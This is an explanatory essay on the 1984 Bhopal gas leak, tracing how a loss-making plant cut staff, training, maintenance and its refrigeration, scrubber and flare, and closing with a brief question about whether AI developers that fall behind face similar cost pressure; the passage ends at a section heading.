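# Cost-cutting at the loss-making Bhopal plant, and whether AI developers that fall behind face the same pressure

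## The Bhopal plant and the gas leak of December 1984

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, the capital of the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. About 40 tonnes of material escaped from a storage tank and drifted over the crowded districts beside the factory. Most of it was methyl isocyanate (MIC), the liquid from which the plant made its insecticide. Thousands of people died and hundreds of thousands were injured, more than in any other industrial accident. The plant was losing money at the time, and most of the equipment that should have stopped such a release was out of use.

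### The owners and the product

Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL) owned and ran the plant. Its American parent, Union Carbide Corporation (UCC), held 50.9% of the shares. The Indian government held 22%, according to Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005). By 1984 UCIL was the twenty-first biggest company in India, with 10,000 employees and revenues of about $170 million. It made batteries, welding equipment, plastics and industrial chemicals as well as pesticides, according to Shrivastava's *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis*.

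The Bhopal plant dates from 1969. Its main product was the insecticide carbaryl, which UCC sold as Sevin. At first the staff only blended and packaged pesticides from purchased ingredients, including small amounts of MIC from the parent company. Under pressure from competitors, UCIL then decided to make the ingredients itself, which was more hazardous. *Learning from Bhopal* (Bloch and Jung, 2017) says the plant's own MIC unit started up on 5 February 1980.

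The process began with carbon monoxide and chlorine, which react to form phosgene, itself a poisonous gas. Phosgene and monomethylamine then gave methylcarbamoyl chloride, and heat split that compound into MIC and hydrogen chloride:

COCl₂ + CH₃NH₂ → CH₃NHCOCl + HCl

CH₃NHCOCl → CH₃NCO (MIC) + HCl

A distillation column separated the MIC from chloroform, the solvent. The purified liquid ran into storage tanks and went from there, as the Sevin unit needed it, into a reactor with 1-naphthol:

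CH₃NCO + C₁₀H₇OH → C₁₀H₇OCONHCH₃ (carbaryl)

MIC was therefore an intermediate, not a raw material or a product the company sold at Bhopal. For that reason, the plant should not have stored so much of it, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014). The same raw materials can be combined in a different order to make carbaryl through a less toxic intermediate, but at a higher manufacturing cost. According to Ayres and Rohatgi's *Bhopal* (1987), another reason chemical companies had rejected this route was that it would have required storing phosgene gas.

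### Why MIC is dangerous

MIC boils at 39°C, which Bhopal usually exceeds at the height of summer. Its vapour is about twice as heavy as air and stays near the ground. The exposure limit for a working day is 0.02 parts per million, compared with 10 for hydrogen sulphide. Dotson, Maier and colleagues (2016), in *Immediately Dangerous to Life or Health (IDLH) Value Profile*, set the immediately dangerous level at 0.12 parts per million for the US government's workplace-safety institute. People begin to smell MIC only at about 2.1 parts per million, some seventeen times higher, so smell gives no useful warning.

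MIC reacts with water to give off carbon dioxide and a great deal of heat, 3,700 BTU per pound of water by Ayres and Rohatgi's figures, or about 8.6 megajoules per kilogram. Each kilogram of water that reacts therefore releases enough heat to bring roughly twenty kilograms of water from freezing point to the boil. The heat speeds up a further reaction, trimerisation, in which MIC molecules join together in threes and release more heat. Rust and other iron compounds catalyse it. Trimerisation runs up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C, so a warm tank is much closer than a cold one to the point where the reaction sustains itself. UCC's investigators, whom Jayaprakash quotes in *The Crime of Union Carbide 08*, calculated that if about 40% of the MIC in a tank reacted, the heat would vaporise the rest.

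### The protective layers as designed

UCIL kept its MIC in three stainless-steel tanks, numbered 610, 611 and 619, under an earth mound and a concrete deck. Each had a volume of about 57 cubic metres. The two working tanks were designed to be kept no more than half full.

The first safeguard was a refrigeration plant that circulated the MIC through heat exchangers and held it near 0°C, with an alarm set at 11°C. The coolant contained no water, so a leak in the exchanger could not start the reaction between MIC and water that the designers feared. Cold MIC can still react with water, but only slowly. UCC's investigators wrote, in an extract reproduced in *UCC’s Report*, that the lower temperature would have "considerably extended the time available for corrective action".

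Nitrogen, an inert gas, filled the space above the liquid at about 2 psi (pounds per square inch) above atmospheric pressure. It kept out moisture, other contaminants, and air, which could have let the flammable vapour ignite. A steady flow of nitrogen also swept stray vapour out of the tank towards the scrubber, as Bloch and Vaughen (2024) explain in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*. Operators were supposed to keep tank 619, the spare, empty so that they could drain some of the liquid into it if something went wrong in tank 610 or 611.

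If pressure in a tank still rose to 40 psi, a thin metal disc would burst and a safety valve would open, letting gas out so that the tank didn't explode. The remaining equipment was meant to destroy the gas or keep it away from people. The vent gas scrubber, a tower 18 metres high, washed escaping vapour with caustic soda, which neutralises MIC. Ayres and Rohatgi put its full capacity at about eight tonnes an hour. The flare tower, with a pilot flame always lit, was meant to burn whatever came through the scrubber or directly from the tanks. The water curtain was a set of jets for knocking down small amounts of gas that the scrubber and flare had missed. The jets reached 12 to 15 metres, but the vent from which the gas escaped in 1984 was 33 metres above the ground. Macleod (2014) notes in *Impressions of Bhopal* that the designers had a ground-level spill in mind. Finally, a siren was meant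 to warn the staff and the neighbourhood.

By 2 December 1984, hardly any of this was ready for use. The refrigeration was off and the temperature alarm was disconnected. The scrubber was on standby, the flare was missing a length of pipe, and tank 619 was not quite empty. Tank 610 had lost its nitrogen pressure in October and held about 41 tonnes of MIC, well over half its capacity. The last batch added to it contained 12 to 16% chloroform, when the limit was 0.5%. In a hot tank, chloroform breaks down into chloride, which corrodes stainless steel and releases the iron that catalyses trimerisation.

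### The night of 2–3 December

At 9:30 p.m. a worker named R. Khan was told to wash out pipes in the MIC unit. Nobody had fitted a slip blind, a metal plate inserted into a pipe joint to block liquid during maintenance. UCC's investigators calculated that between 450 and 900 kilograms of water got into tank 610, according to the summary in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985). It is still disputed whether the water came from Khan's hose.

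The pressure gauge for tank 610 showed about 2 psi at 10:20 p.m. The shift changed at 10:45, and at 11 p.m. the gauge showed 10 psi. That was within the plant's working range, and nobody has established whether the new control-room operator, S. Dey, knew of the earlier reading. Ayres and Rohatgi give a more critical account, in which both Dey and the MIC supervisor, S. Qureshi, assumed the instruments were faulty, as many of the plant's gauges were, and did not investigate further.

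Around 11:30 p.m. workers felt their eyes sting and went looking for a leak. Small leaks happened from time to time and caused little alarm. One of the workers, V. N. Singh, found a steady drip on the outside of the MIC unit and told Qureshi at 11:45. Qureshi decided to deal with it after the tea break.

Soon after midnight the reaction ran out of control. UCC's timetable puts this at 12:15 a.m. and Ayres and Rohatgi's at about 12:40, and accounts of the following hour differ by similar amounts. The pressure climbed past 30 psi and then jumped to 55, the top of the gauge. The disc burst and the safety valve opened. A supervisor who ran out to the tank felt heat radiating from it and heard the tank rumbling and the valve screeching above. The concrete over the tank cracked. The temperature inside must have passed 200°C, and material was escaping at an average of about 18 tonnes an hour, more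 than twice what the scrubber could have neutralised at full capacity.

The staff then tried the protective equipment. They started the scrubber's pumps, but the flow meter showed no flow. The caustic soda was warm the next morning, a sign that it had absorbed some of the gas, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Nobody opened the valve to the spare tank, reportedly because its gauge showed it about a fifth full, but it held less than a tonne. At 1 a.m. Qureshi telephoned the assistant plant manager, S. P. Choudhary, who ordered the flare lit and learned that it did not work. Workers aimed fire hoses at the stack, but the water did not reach the top.

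Dey had sounded the toxic-gas siren at 12:50 a.m. After five minutes, staff switched off the part that the neighbourhood could hear, as plant procedure required, and it did not sound at full blast again until 2:30. Even a longer alarm might have confused people, because it sounded the same as the drills the factory held about twenty times a week, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World’s Deadliest Industrial Disaster Exposed 500,000 People to Toxic Gas*. The plant manager, J. Mukund, learned of the leak from the city magistrate at 1:45 a.m. The release ended when the safety valve closed again, between 1:30 and 2:30 a.m. by UCC's timetable, or around 3 a.m. by Jayaprakash's account.

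Nobody inside the plant died. Outside, a layer of warmer air held the cloud close to the ground, and a light wind carried it south-east into the shanty towns that had grown up along the boundary. The police told people to run, and many who ran breathed in more gas than if they had stayed put. Lying on the floor indoors with a wet cloth over the face protected people effectively, but UCIL had never told the residents or the city's doctors this.

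### The dead and injured, and the legal outcome

Pulmonary oedema, in which fluid fills the lungs, killed more than 3,000 people within three days, according to the toxicology review *The Bhopal accident and methyl isocyanate toxicity* (1993). Other figures for the death toll vary widely, partly because they cover different periods.

| Source of the figure | Deaths | Injured or exposed |
|---|---|---|
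| Ayres and Rohatgi | At least 1,750, probably as many as 2,500 | 50,000 or more injured |
| Shrivastava | Over 2,000 by morning; 1,500 more in later months | 300,000 injured |
| Madhya Pradesh government, cited by the French Ministry for Sustainable Development | 3,787, including 2,259 immediate deaths | Over 500,000 poisoned |
| Other estimates collected by the French Ministry for Sustainable Development | 5,000 to 25,000 | 200,000 to 800,000 injured |
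| Broughton | About 3,800 at once; up to 10,000 in the first days; 15,000 to 20,000 early deaths over the next two decades | Over 500,000 exposed |
| Compensation awards to October 2003, cited by Broughton | 15,310 | 554,895 injured |

The official count of 3,787 deaths is best read as a minimum, and later studies are unlikely to settle the true number. Families buried or cremated many of the dead before anyone had registered them, and many survivors left the city and dropped out of the medical studies. Many of those exposed were poor and malnourished and had symptoms before the leak, which makes the gas's long-term effects hard to isolate.

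In 1989 UCC agreed to pay the Indian government $470 million in a settlement mediated by India's Supreme Court. The sum was based partly on a disputed count of 3,000 dead and 102,000 permanently disabled. On 7 June 2010 a Bhopal court convicted eight former UCIL executives of causing death by negligence. One had already died, and the court gave the other seven the maximum sentence of two years in prison but released them on bail.

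### The question about firms in decline

Falling sales reduce a plant's income but not its hazard. The MIC unit at Bhopal had stopped producing in October 1984, yet six weeks later tank 610 still held enough MIC to kill thousands of people. A company in that position can keep paying for protection at a loss, remove the hazard and close, or carry on with less protection. Macleod, a new engineer in 1984 at a Scottish fertiliser factory owned by the British company ICI, remembers a recorded speech played to staff a few months after the disaster, in which ICI's head, John Harvey-Jones, said that if ICI could not afford to run a process safely, it should not run it at all. ICI later shut that factory's loss-making units one by one, and kept up training and maintenance until they closed. UCIL instead carried on with less protection. Whether losing money makes a company more likely to do what UCIL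 did, and how much of the disaster it explains, matters well beyond the chemical industry, including for AI developers that have fallen behind their rivals.

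## How falling pesticide sales led to cuts in staff and maintenance

### The plans for Bhopal

UCIL first applied to manufacture pesticides in India in 1966, when the prospects looked good. Farmers were planting new varieties of wheat, rice and cotton that needed fertiliser and pesticide, and the government wanted Indian factories to supply them. The government also bought pesticide for its campaign against malaria. *Hazard Concerns* (Tyabji, 2012) reports that India's pesticide use rose from 8,620 tonnes in 1961 to 65,000 tonnes in 1983.

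UCIL took nine years to get the licence. A first provisional approval lapsed, UCIL applied again in 1970, and in 1973 UCC's management approved a plan to make MIC and MIC-based pesticides at Bhopal. The government granted the licence in October 1975. R. K. Sahi, then a deputy director in the industry ministry, told an Indian newspaper in 2010 that the whole department had opposed the licence because they knew the technology was obsolete. UCIL had told the government that UCC's MIC process had improved dramatically over the previous three years. But according to a 1972 UCC memo, the MIC unit in West Virginia had run for only 448 days since late 1965, and almost every item in it had failed and needed replacing.

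The licence shows how large a business the company had in mind. Tyabji gives the limit as 5,250 tonnes of pesticide a year, and Peterson (2008), in *Bhopal Plant Disaster*, as 5,000. Shrivastava's figure of 50,000 tonnes is almost certainly a slip, because it would have been more than three-quarters of all the pesticide India used in 1983.

UCC also hoped to sell MIC itself to other manufacturers in India and elsewhere in Asia, which helps explain the size of the storage tanks. Edward Munoz, UCIL's managing director when the plant was first designed, said in a sworn statement in January 1985 that he had recommended keeping only token amounts of MIC in small containers. UCC overruled him. After the disaster, two international union federations, the ICFTU and the ICEF, sent investigators to Bhopal, who also reported that UCC had insisted on large tanks over the objections of UCIL's engineers.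 Jones (1988) quotes their report at length in *Corporate Killing*.

Losses cannot explain some of the cost-cutting at Bhopal, because it dates from this period, when there were no losses yet and the company still expected to make money. The designers asked for the minimum instrumentation "suiting Indian conditions" and chose pneumatic controls over electronic ones, saying that electronic parts were not available in India. They turned down a commercial process for making carbon monoxide because the licence fee was payable in dollars. Bhopal also lacked the computerised alarms used in West Virginia. Its managers relied on workers to detect MIC leaks by noticing that their eyes stung, a method that UCC's own handling procedures ruled out.

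In the winter of 1978, with the Bhopal project about half complete, UCC's managers worried about rising costs and shrinking estimates of Indian demand. They discussed a smaller design but decided that the work had gone too far to change. In 1979 UCC called Bhopal the major critical issue in its worldwide agrochemical business because the plant was too large for its market. Tyabji takes these details from a memorandum that India's lawyers filed against UCC in New York in 1985. UCC's opponents therefore chose what to include, but a company would be unlikely to describe its own project this way unless it believed it.

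The plant also had trouble with 1-naphthol, the other main ingredient of Sevin. UCIL built a unit to make it by a process its own chemists had worked out in 1969. UCIL finished the unit in 1978, but it soon failed. UCIL spent another $2 million rebuilding it, with the work ending in 1981. The unit soon failed again, so the plant had to import 1-naphthol from UCC.

In 1981, after reviewing production costs, UCC suggested that UCIL import its MIC too. The Indian government refused. It had approved the project to get local production, and it now also set a cut-off of January 1985 for imports of 1-naphthol. Before the MIC unit opened, UCIL had brought MIC from the United States in 200-litre steel drums, by ship to Bombay and then by road. If the government had agreed to imports, UCIL could have closed the MIC unit three years before the leak. It would still have handled MIC, but presumably in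 drums again instead of large tanks. UCC later emphasized the government's part in the project. Keenan (1986), the American judge who sent the victims' lawsuits to India, accepted in *In re* a statement from UCC's side that UCIL made its pesticides at Bhopal at the government's request and with its approval.

### Sales, output and losses

Farmers had been moving away from UCIL's pesticides since 1977, mostly to cheaper Indian products. Shrivastava counts more than 300 small manufacturers competing with UCIL, while Tyabji counts over 50 new firms, which sold more than 200 varieties of pesticide. They are probably counting different things, but UCIL had many competitors by either count. At the expensive end of the market, newer carbofuran pesticides under development in the United States and Europe looked likely to make Sevin obsolete. The government needed less pesticide because malaria was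 under control. Then droughts and crop failures in the early 1980s left many farmers in debt and with little to spend on pesticide.

Bad harvests can't fully explain UCIL's falling sales, because India's total pesticide use had grown more than sevenfold in two decades. UCIL had built a large plant to make one family of pesticides, and competitors were selling cheaper alternatives.

The plant made 2,308 tonnes of pesticide in 1982, 44% of the 5,250 tonnes its licence allowed, and 1,647 tonnes in 1983, or 31%. For 1984, Broughton and Tyabji both put production at a quarter of capacity, and Peterson puts it at about a fifth by the autumn. Just after the disaster, Alexander wrote in *A Calamity for Union Carbide*, in Time magazine, that the plant had been running at less than a third. These figures are compatible if output was still falling. "Less than a third" fits 1983, and a quarter or a fifth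 of the licensed amount would be roughly 1,050 to 1,300 tonnes.

According to Peterson, the plant made a modest profit in 1981 and lost money after that. Its annual losses are harder to establish, but the sales figures give an idea of the scale. Alexander reported that sales of the plant's products fell 23% in 1983, to $17 million. That was about a tenth of UCIL's revenue, close to the 8% that Tyabji gives, and about 0.2% of the $9 billion in total sales that UCC, the parent company, made that year.

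The owners' finances matter for any comparison with other companies. The Bhopal plant was in financial difficulty, but UCIL was a large company with several other businesses, and UCC had assets of $10 billion, despite weak divisions in the United States at the time. They could have paid for a full crew and working equipment at Bhopal for as long as any MIC remained there. Instead, they chose to spend less on a small operation with poor prospects.

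### The attempts to sell or dismantle the plant

UCC and UCIL discussed what to do with the plant from 1982 to 1984. By Tyabji's account, UCC decided to dismantle it and spread its manufacturing among other countries, but UCIL's managers resisted and the plan was dropped. Under the compromise Tyabji describes, the plant would stay open on condition that UCIL cut costs considerably, including through large staff cuts.

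Under a new plan in February 1984, UCC would keep the MIC unit, which it considered strategically important, and dispose of the rest. The Bhopal plant would have kept making its most dangerous chemical while giving up the pesticide business that used it.

Sources disagree about when the final order to close the plant came. Broughton writes that local managers received instructions in July 1984 to close it and prepare it for sale. When no buyer came forward, UCIL planned to take apart the key production units and ship them to another developing country. Tyabji dates the instruction to close to November 1984. Each relies on a different book about the disaster, and there may have been more than one instruction. The earlier date fits the staff's actions somewhat better, because by October they were already using up the plant's stocks of chemicals to prepare it for sale.

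As the plant wound down, the MIC unit used up those stocks in October by combining the last of its phosgene and methylamine. This produced about 62 tons of MIC, of which about 22 went into tank 611 and the rest into tank 610. The plan was to draw it off a ton at a time for the final batches of Sevin. On 31 October two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her, riots broke out in Bhopal, and the authorities imposed a curfew that lasted several weeks. Evening and night shift workers had difficulty getting to and from work, and the plant made little Sevin for much of November, leaving it with a large amount of MIC and few ways of using it quickly.

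### The cuts in staff

Cost-cutting peaked in 1983 with what the company called the Operation Improvement Program. Macleod describes the programme's cuts to staffing, maintenance and training as "savage". UCIL encouraged permanent workers to retire early and laid off 300 temporary workers. It also put 150 permanent workers in a pool, and managers assigned them to jobs as needed. The pool was equivalent to nearly a quarter of the plant's roughly 650 permanent jobs at the time of the disaster.

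The MIC unit lost half its operators and most of its supervisors.

| | Before the cuts | By December 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors on each MIC shift | 3 | 1 |
| Operators on each MIC shift | 12 | 6 |
| Maintenance workers on a crew | 6 | 2 |
| Maintenance supervisors | On all three shifts | Day shift only |

According to Peterson, UCC recommended the figures for supervisors and operators in the first column. The maintenance crew shrank around mid-1984 as part of a cost-cutting drive, according to *Bhopal Lives*. UCIL abolished the posts of maintenance supervisor on the second and third shifts a few days before the leak. Macleod links the failure to fit a slip blind on 2 December to the shortage of maintenance staff.

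These cuts saved very little. According to UCIL's 1984 accounts, which Macleod cites, a full-time worker cost between 32,000 and 80,000 rupees a year, or roughly $2,700 to $6,800 at the time. On those figures, taking two supervisors and six operators off each of three shifts would have saved between $65,000 and $165,000 a year. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because supervisors may have cost more and a unit that runs every day needs extra people to cover days off, but it would still be around 1% of the plant's sales.

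The local unions said the staff cuts had gone too far, and on the MIC unit they had the better argument. Low production seemed to justify smaller crews, since a plant that makes half as much Sevin needs fewer people to pack and load it. But workers still have to monitor the stored MIC, possibly more closely, because it stays in the tanks longer.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the cost-cutting programme. Sinha (2008), in *Comments by Indra Sinha on the sequence of events*, writes that UCC's executives in the United States instructed the Indian managers to carry it out. Sinha is a novelist who has worked with the survivors for many years and is plainly on their side. Tyabji also writes that UCIL made the cuts under pressure from its parent. UCC at first stressed that Bhopal met the same standards as its American plant, but within two weeks of the leak it was saying that applying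 those standards "is left to the local company". Both sides had a great deal of money at stake. There is reasonably good evidence that UCC pressed UCIL to reduce losses, but much weaker evidence that anyone in the United States chose which posts to remove.

### Training and the loss of experienced workers

When the MIC unit opened, its operators needed a science degree or a diploma in engineering. UCC trained the first Indian managers and supervisors at its West Virginia plant, but they began to leave for better jobs as Bhopal's prospects worsened. Most of the original MIC operators had resigned by 1982, before the main cuts, and UCIL replaced them with people with less training.

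UCIL at first considered eight weeks of training enough for the replacements. Later it brought in workers from other plants and put some of them in charge of an operator's position after 14 days in the MIC unit. One technician had a letter promising six months of training, but after five weeks the managers told him to end his training and start work as a full operator. The operating manual existed only in English. The production supervisor on duty the night of the leak had come from one of the company's battery plants a month earlier.

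Workers told the union investigators that managers often assigned them to jobs they were not qualified to do, and that UCIL cut their pay if they refused. Most said they had received no training or information about the dangers of MIC. They gave these interviews after the disaster, when they had strong reason to blame the company and UCC was looking for ways to blame them. But UCC's own inspectors had noted in 1982 that the plant was assigning workers to jobs they were not qualified to do. The Delhi Science Forum, an Indian group, published the first report on the disaster. According to CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010), it blamed cost-cutting for leaving the plant short of experienced people, with untrained ones in critical positions.

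The departures of skilled engineers are easy to overlook because UCIL did not order them. Skilled engineers who hear that their plant is for sale will start looking for other jobs, and the best qualified will usually find them first. UCIL could have paid them more to stay until the MIC was gone, but there is no sign that it tried.

### The safety audit of 1982

The plant had a poor safety record even before the 1983 programme. A fire in the 1-naphthol store in November 1978 burned for ten hours. In December 1981 a worker, Mohammed Ashraf Khan, died after exposure to phosgene during a repair. Managers said he had ignored safety precautions, while his fellow workers blamed the head of production. A second phosgene leak, in February 1982, left 16 workers seriously ill on a day when senior UCC executives were visiting. A union leader said there were at least ten accidents during the plant's Safety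 Week that April.

In May 1982, UCC sent a team of safety experts from the United States to inspect the carbon monoxide, MIC and Sevin units. They found 61 problems and classed 30 of them as major. Their confidential report warned that a leak could result from "equipment failure, operation problems or maintenance problems". CounterPunch adds that they did not comment on the basic design of the safety systems or mention that operators already left the refrigeration unit off most of the time.

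Macleod writes that UCC did not follow up the audit's recommendations, and Shrivastava lists the failure to act on them among the causes of the disaster. However, after the Indian press obtained the audit in December 1984, UCC gave American reporters a document that set out the problems and the steps it said it had taken to correct them. Some repairs may well have followed the audit. But the auditors had criticised the use of unqualified staff, and workers still described it to union investigators after the leak. At least one important finding therefore led to no lasting change, and cuts in the two years after the audit made the problem worse.

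In October 1982, five months after the inspection, a broken valve released MIC, injured four workers and sent people in nearby neighbourhoods running from their homes with burning eyes. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had begun publishing warnings about the plant a few weeks earlier. In March 1983 a Bhopal lawyer, Shahnawaz Khan, served a legal notice on UCIL about the danger to people living nearby. Mukund, the plant manager, wrote back that the allegations were baseless and that the plant took all precautions. Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 06* also reproduces Mukund's same-day reply to a union leader who complained in August 1984 about air pollution inside the works. Mukund asked him to stop making "vague and general complaints".

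The unions had also lost some of their power to object. After the 1982 leaks, they put up 6,000 posters around the city to warn residents, and one leader went on hunger strike at the factory gate. UCIL banned union meetings inside the plant and dismissed two union leaders. The unions then focused on protecting individual workers and said less about the danger to the city.

UCC could act quickly on an audit when it wanted to. In July 1984 its experts inspected the MIC unit in West Virginia and warned that water might get into a storage tank and start a runaway reaction. They were most worried about tanks that held MIC for long periods, because staff sampled them less often and might miss contamination. UCC had the report on 11 September and made changes at the American plant within a month. According to Jayaprakash, nothing was done at Bhopal, where tank 610 was about to hold MIC for six weeks.

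### Repairs and work-arounds

With two people on a maintenance crew, faulty equipment went unrepaired. The union investigators found that the pressure, temperature and level indicators on the MIC tanks had been malfunctioning for more than a year. Workers had long complained about poor maintenance.

The most consequential improvisation was to move MIC out of the storage tanks with nitrogen pressure, because the pumps were unreliable. Macleod explains that the staff diverted this nitrogen from the vents. The method worked as long as a tank was gas-tight. Tank 610 stopped holding pressure in October 1984, and repeated attempts to transfer its contents failed. The staff left them in the tank and drew MIC for the Sevin unit from tank 611 instead.

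A working pump would have given the staff another way to empty the tank. The loss of nitrogen pressure also left the MIC less protected from contaminants. Using nitrogen instead of pumps to move the MIC had been reasonable enough while everything else worked, and it had kept a struggling plant in production without the expense of better pumps. But it meant that moving the MIC and protecting it both depended on a single supply of gas.

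Macleod, who later worked with Indian engineers on a large investment programme, compares this to *jugaad*, a Hindi word for a clever, cheap fix made with whatever is at hand. She admires it elsewhere but thinks it has no place in a high-hazard chemical plant. Operators anywhere will improvise if they have a production target and no money for repairs, though the comparison may make the problem sound peculiarly Indian. At Bhopal, no improvisation could replace the refrigeration, scrubber and flare.

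### Why the state did not intervene

Madhya Pradesh was a poor, largely agricultural state that badly wanted industry. Its government had supplied the land for the plant on a favourable 99-year lease, and UCIL's executives kept on good terms with local politicians. The plant offered well-paid work to both technicians and labourers. Broughton writes that the local government knew about the safety problems but was reluctant to impose heavy safety and pollution controls on a struggling business because it feared losing such a large employer.

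The company's losses weakened outside supervision as well as maintenance. An inspector who orders expensive repairs at a profitable factory can expect the owners to pay. At Bhopal, where the owners were already thinking of leaving, the same order might have closed the plant, and officials would have had to answer for the lost jobs. Yet closing the plant would have been the best outcome for the city, provided that someone first disposed of the methyl isocyanate.

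Officials had been reluctant to act even before the losses began, however. In 1975 the state adopted a plan for Bhopal that set aside a district for hazardous industry about 15 miles from the centre. In 1976 its planning board classified UCIL's plant as "general industry", which allowed the company to build the new units on its existing site. That same year, the plant's two unions wrote to the factory inspector and the state's labour ministry about pollution inside the plant, but received no reply.

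Meanwhile the city spread to the factory fence. The state owned much of the empty land there, and newcomers settled on it because they thought the government was less likely to evict them than a private owner. In April 1984 the state government accepted that it could not move the squatters and gave them certificates of ownership for their plots of about 50 square metres each. The party in power wanted their votes, and the certificates also protected them from swindlers who had been posing as landlords and charging rent. By then the plant had been losing money for more than two years.

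## Why the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were idle

The refrigeration plant, the vent gas scrubber and the flare tower went out of use at different times, and saving money was the direct motive for only part of what happened. Popular accounts often blame cost-cutting for all three.

### The refrigeration plant

UCC's investigators reported in March 1985 that the refrigeration had stopped working in June 1984. In their timetable, which Loss Prevention Bulletin summarises, they named nobody as having ordered this. Witnesses at the criminal trial dated the change more than two years earlier. *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others*, the 2010 judgment of the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal, records that a defence witness, T. R. Raghuraman, attributed the decision to Warren Woomer, an engineer from UCC who managed the plant until December 1982. Another defence witness,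 N. C. Agnihotri, named both Woomer and the production manager, S. P. Choudhary. According to CounterPunch, Raghuraman's testimony was based on a technical instruction note of 12 January 1982. From then on, the staff ran the refrigeration only when they were moving MIC to the Sevin unit or into drums.

The immediate reason for idling the refrigeration unit was a leaking pump. MIC reached the unit only while a circulation pump was running, and the seals on these pumps kept failing. According to *Learning from Bhopal*, a metal seal failed in early January 1982 and staff replaced it with a ceramic one, which resisted fouling better but was weaker. On 9 January the new seal shattered, releasing a large amount of MIC and sending about 25 workers to hospital with serious injuries. The instruction note followed three days later. Turning off the pump protected the people working near it but left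 the MIC warm.

Sources also give three other dates. A. Venu Gopal, the production superintendent, testified that the plant decided in February 1984 that it no longer needed the refrigeration. A teaching case from ICMR, an Indian publisher of management case studies, says that Mukund, the plant manager, ordered the main safety systems shut down in the autumn of 1983 because the factory was no longer active. Bloch, an engineer who co-wrote *Learning from Bhopal*, writes (2020) that the refrigeration worked until a pump seal leaked in October 1984.

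| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | Continuous cooling ends | Dated instruction note; defence testimony |
| Autumn 1983 | Mukund shuts down the main safety systems | ICMR's teaching case |
| February 1984 | Plant decides it no longer needs the refrigeration | Venu Gopal's testimony |
| June 1984 | Refrigeration taken out of service | UCC's investigation |
| 19 October 1984 | Pump failure ends cooling of tank 610 | Bloch |

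January 1982 is the best-documented date for the end of continuous cooling, because a plant document supports it. The testimony is weaker because the witnesses spoke for the defendants nearly three decades later. It helped the defence to blame an American who was not on trial and to argue that the plant had run safely for years without cooling. Raghuraman also said that the refrigeration was already not cooling the stored MIC when he joined in 1980, which does not fit a decision made in 1982. But V. K. Behl, the safety manager until May 1984, agreed that it had closed long before the leak. If he was speaking from experience, the trouble began before June 1984. UCC also had a reason to prefer the June 1984 date, since Woomer had left by then and, according to Ayres and Rohatgi, no American advisers lived at Bhopal after 1982.

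Most of the dates can be read as stages of a single shutdown. The plant began cooling only occasionally in 1982, its managers decided in February 1984 that it needed no cooling, and they took the system out of service in June. According to a survivors' charity diagram that Macleod reproduces, UCIL also shipped the Freon refrigerant to other plants. The autumn 1983 date is the least convincing, because the factory went on making MIC for another year.

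Bloch's October date is harder to assess. In Bloch's account, the staff kept filling tank 610 for three days after the pump failed, although their procedures required refrigeration during filling. UCC's timetable records that mixing in tank 610 stopped on 19 October, so the pump probably did fail that day. But a pump can push MIC through a heat exchanger that has no refrigerant on the other side, so a working pump does not show that the MIC was cold until then.

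Storing MIC warm broke the company's own rules. UCIL's 1979 operating manual required staff to circulate the tank contents continuously through the refrigeration unit and keep them below 5°C. UCC's brochure on MIC allowed up to 15°C but recommended about 0°C. The managers did have a technical argument. In a February 1979 report, A. K. Tauri concluded that commercial MIC could be stored at ambient temperature because traces of phosgene stopped it from reacting with itself. Ayres and Rohatgi confirm that chemists generally thought commercial MIC fairly stable for this reason, and they knew of no case before Bhopal of it reacting with itself spontaneously.

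The argument holds only while the MIC stays clean. Water destroys phosgene, and Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that as little as half a kilogram of water could remove all the phosgene from the tank. The refrigeration was mainly there in case something contaminated the MIC. The court noted that no UCC or UCIL manual had adopted Tauri's conclusion, and that UCC still refrigerated its MIC in West Virginia, where the climate is much cooler. *Learning from Bhopal* reports that UCIL rewrote its safety manuals in 1983 and 1984 to match what the staff were doing. Yet Venu Gopal cited a 1984 operating manual that still gave 15°C as the maximum temperature.

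### What turning off the refrigeration saved

The often-repeated figure of $37.68 a day can be traced no further back than *How $37.68 a day could have saved Bhopal* (Keswani, 2010), by the journalist who had warned about the plant in 1982. Keswani reprints telexes and quotes a confidential company memo, giving its date, but cites no document for this number.

Keswani describes the $37.68 as the cost of Freon, which is odd because Freon circulates in a closed loop and a sound system loses very little. At the exchange rate of the time, the sum was about 450 rupees, close to the "few hundred rupees" of electricity a day in ICMR's teaching case. Both figures may come from a single estimate of what the refrigeration cost to run. Ayres and Rohatgi also wrote that the aim was "apparently" to save electricity. The sum is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

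Shutting off the refrigeration saved about $13,750 a year. According to the court, UCIL's accounts showed that Bhopal had lost nearly 50 million rupees, or about $4.2 million, in the ten months before the disaster. Ten months without refrigeration would have reduced that loss by about a quarter of one per cent.

Small savings may still have mattered to managers who had already made the large ones. In the memo that Keswani quotes, dated 24 February 1984, one executive of Union Carbide Eastern, UCC's regional company in Hong Kong, told another that the previous year's cuts, including the loss of 335 jobs, were saving $1.25 million a year, but warned that "future savings will not be easy". By Venu Gopal's account, the plant decided that same month that it could do without refrigeration. The timing suggests a link, but the passages Keswani quotes do not mention refrigeration.

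It is also unclear how much UCC knew. In August 1984 Mukund telexed the West Virginia plant to ask whether Bhopal could standardise on asbestos instead of Teflon in certain gaskets, partly to save money. UCC's engineer replied that the specifications could be revised "to reflect your decision". This suggests that UCC gave advice and Mukund decided, although Keswani reads the exchange as proof of UCC's day-to-day control of Bhopal. Still, managers who consulted UCC about gaskets are unlikely to have gone more than two years without telling it about the refrigeration. According to Raghuraman, UCC's auditors raised no objection in May 1982, four months after the instruction note.

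The defence told the court that the refrigeration unit was in working order and only switched off. Restarting it would still have required a pump that did not leak and, if UCIL had sent the old Freon away, a new charge of Freon. The pump was the harder requirement, since Bloch writes that no MIC pump seal at Bhopal had ever lasted more than a month of continuous running. The 1982 auditors had recommended pumps with double seals, which would have cost more than switching the system back on but might have removed the original reason for switching it off.

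### The disconnected temperature alarm

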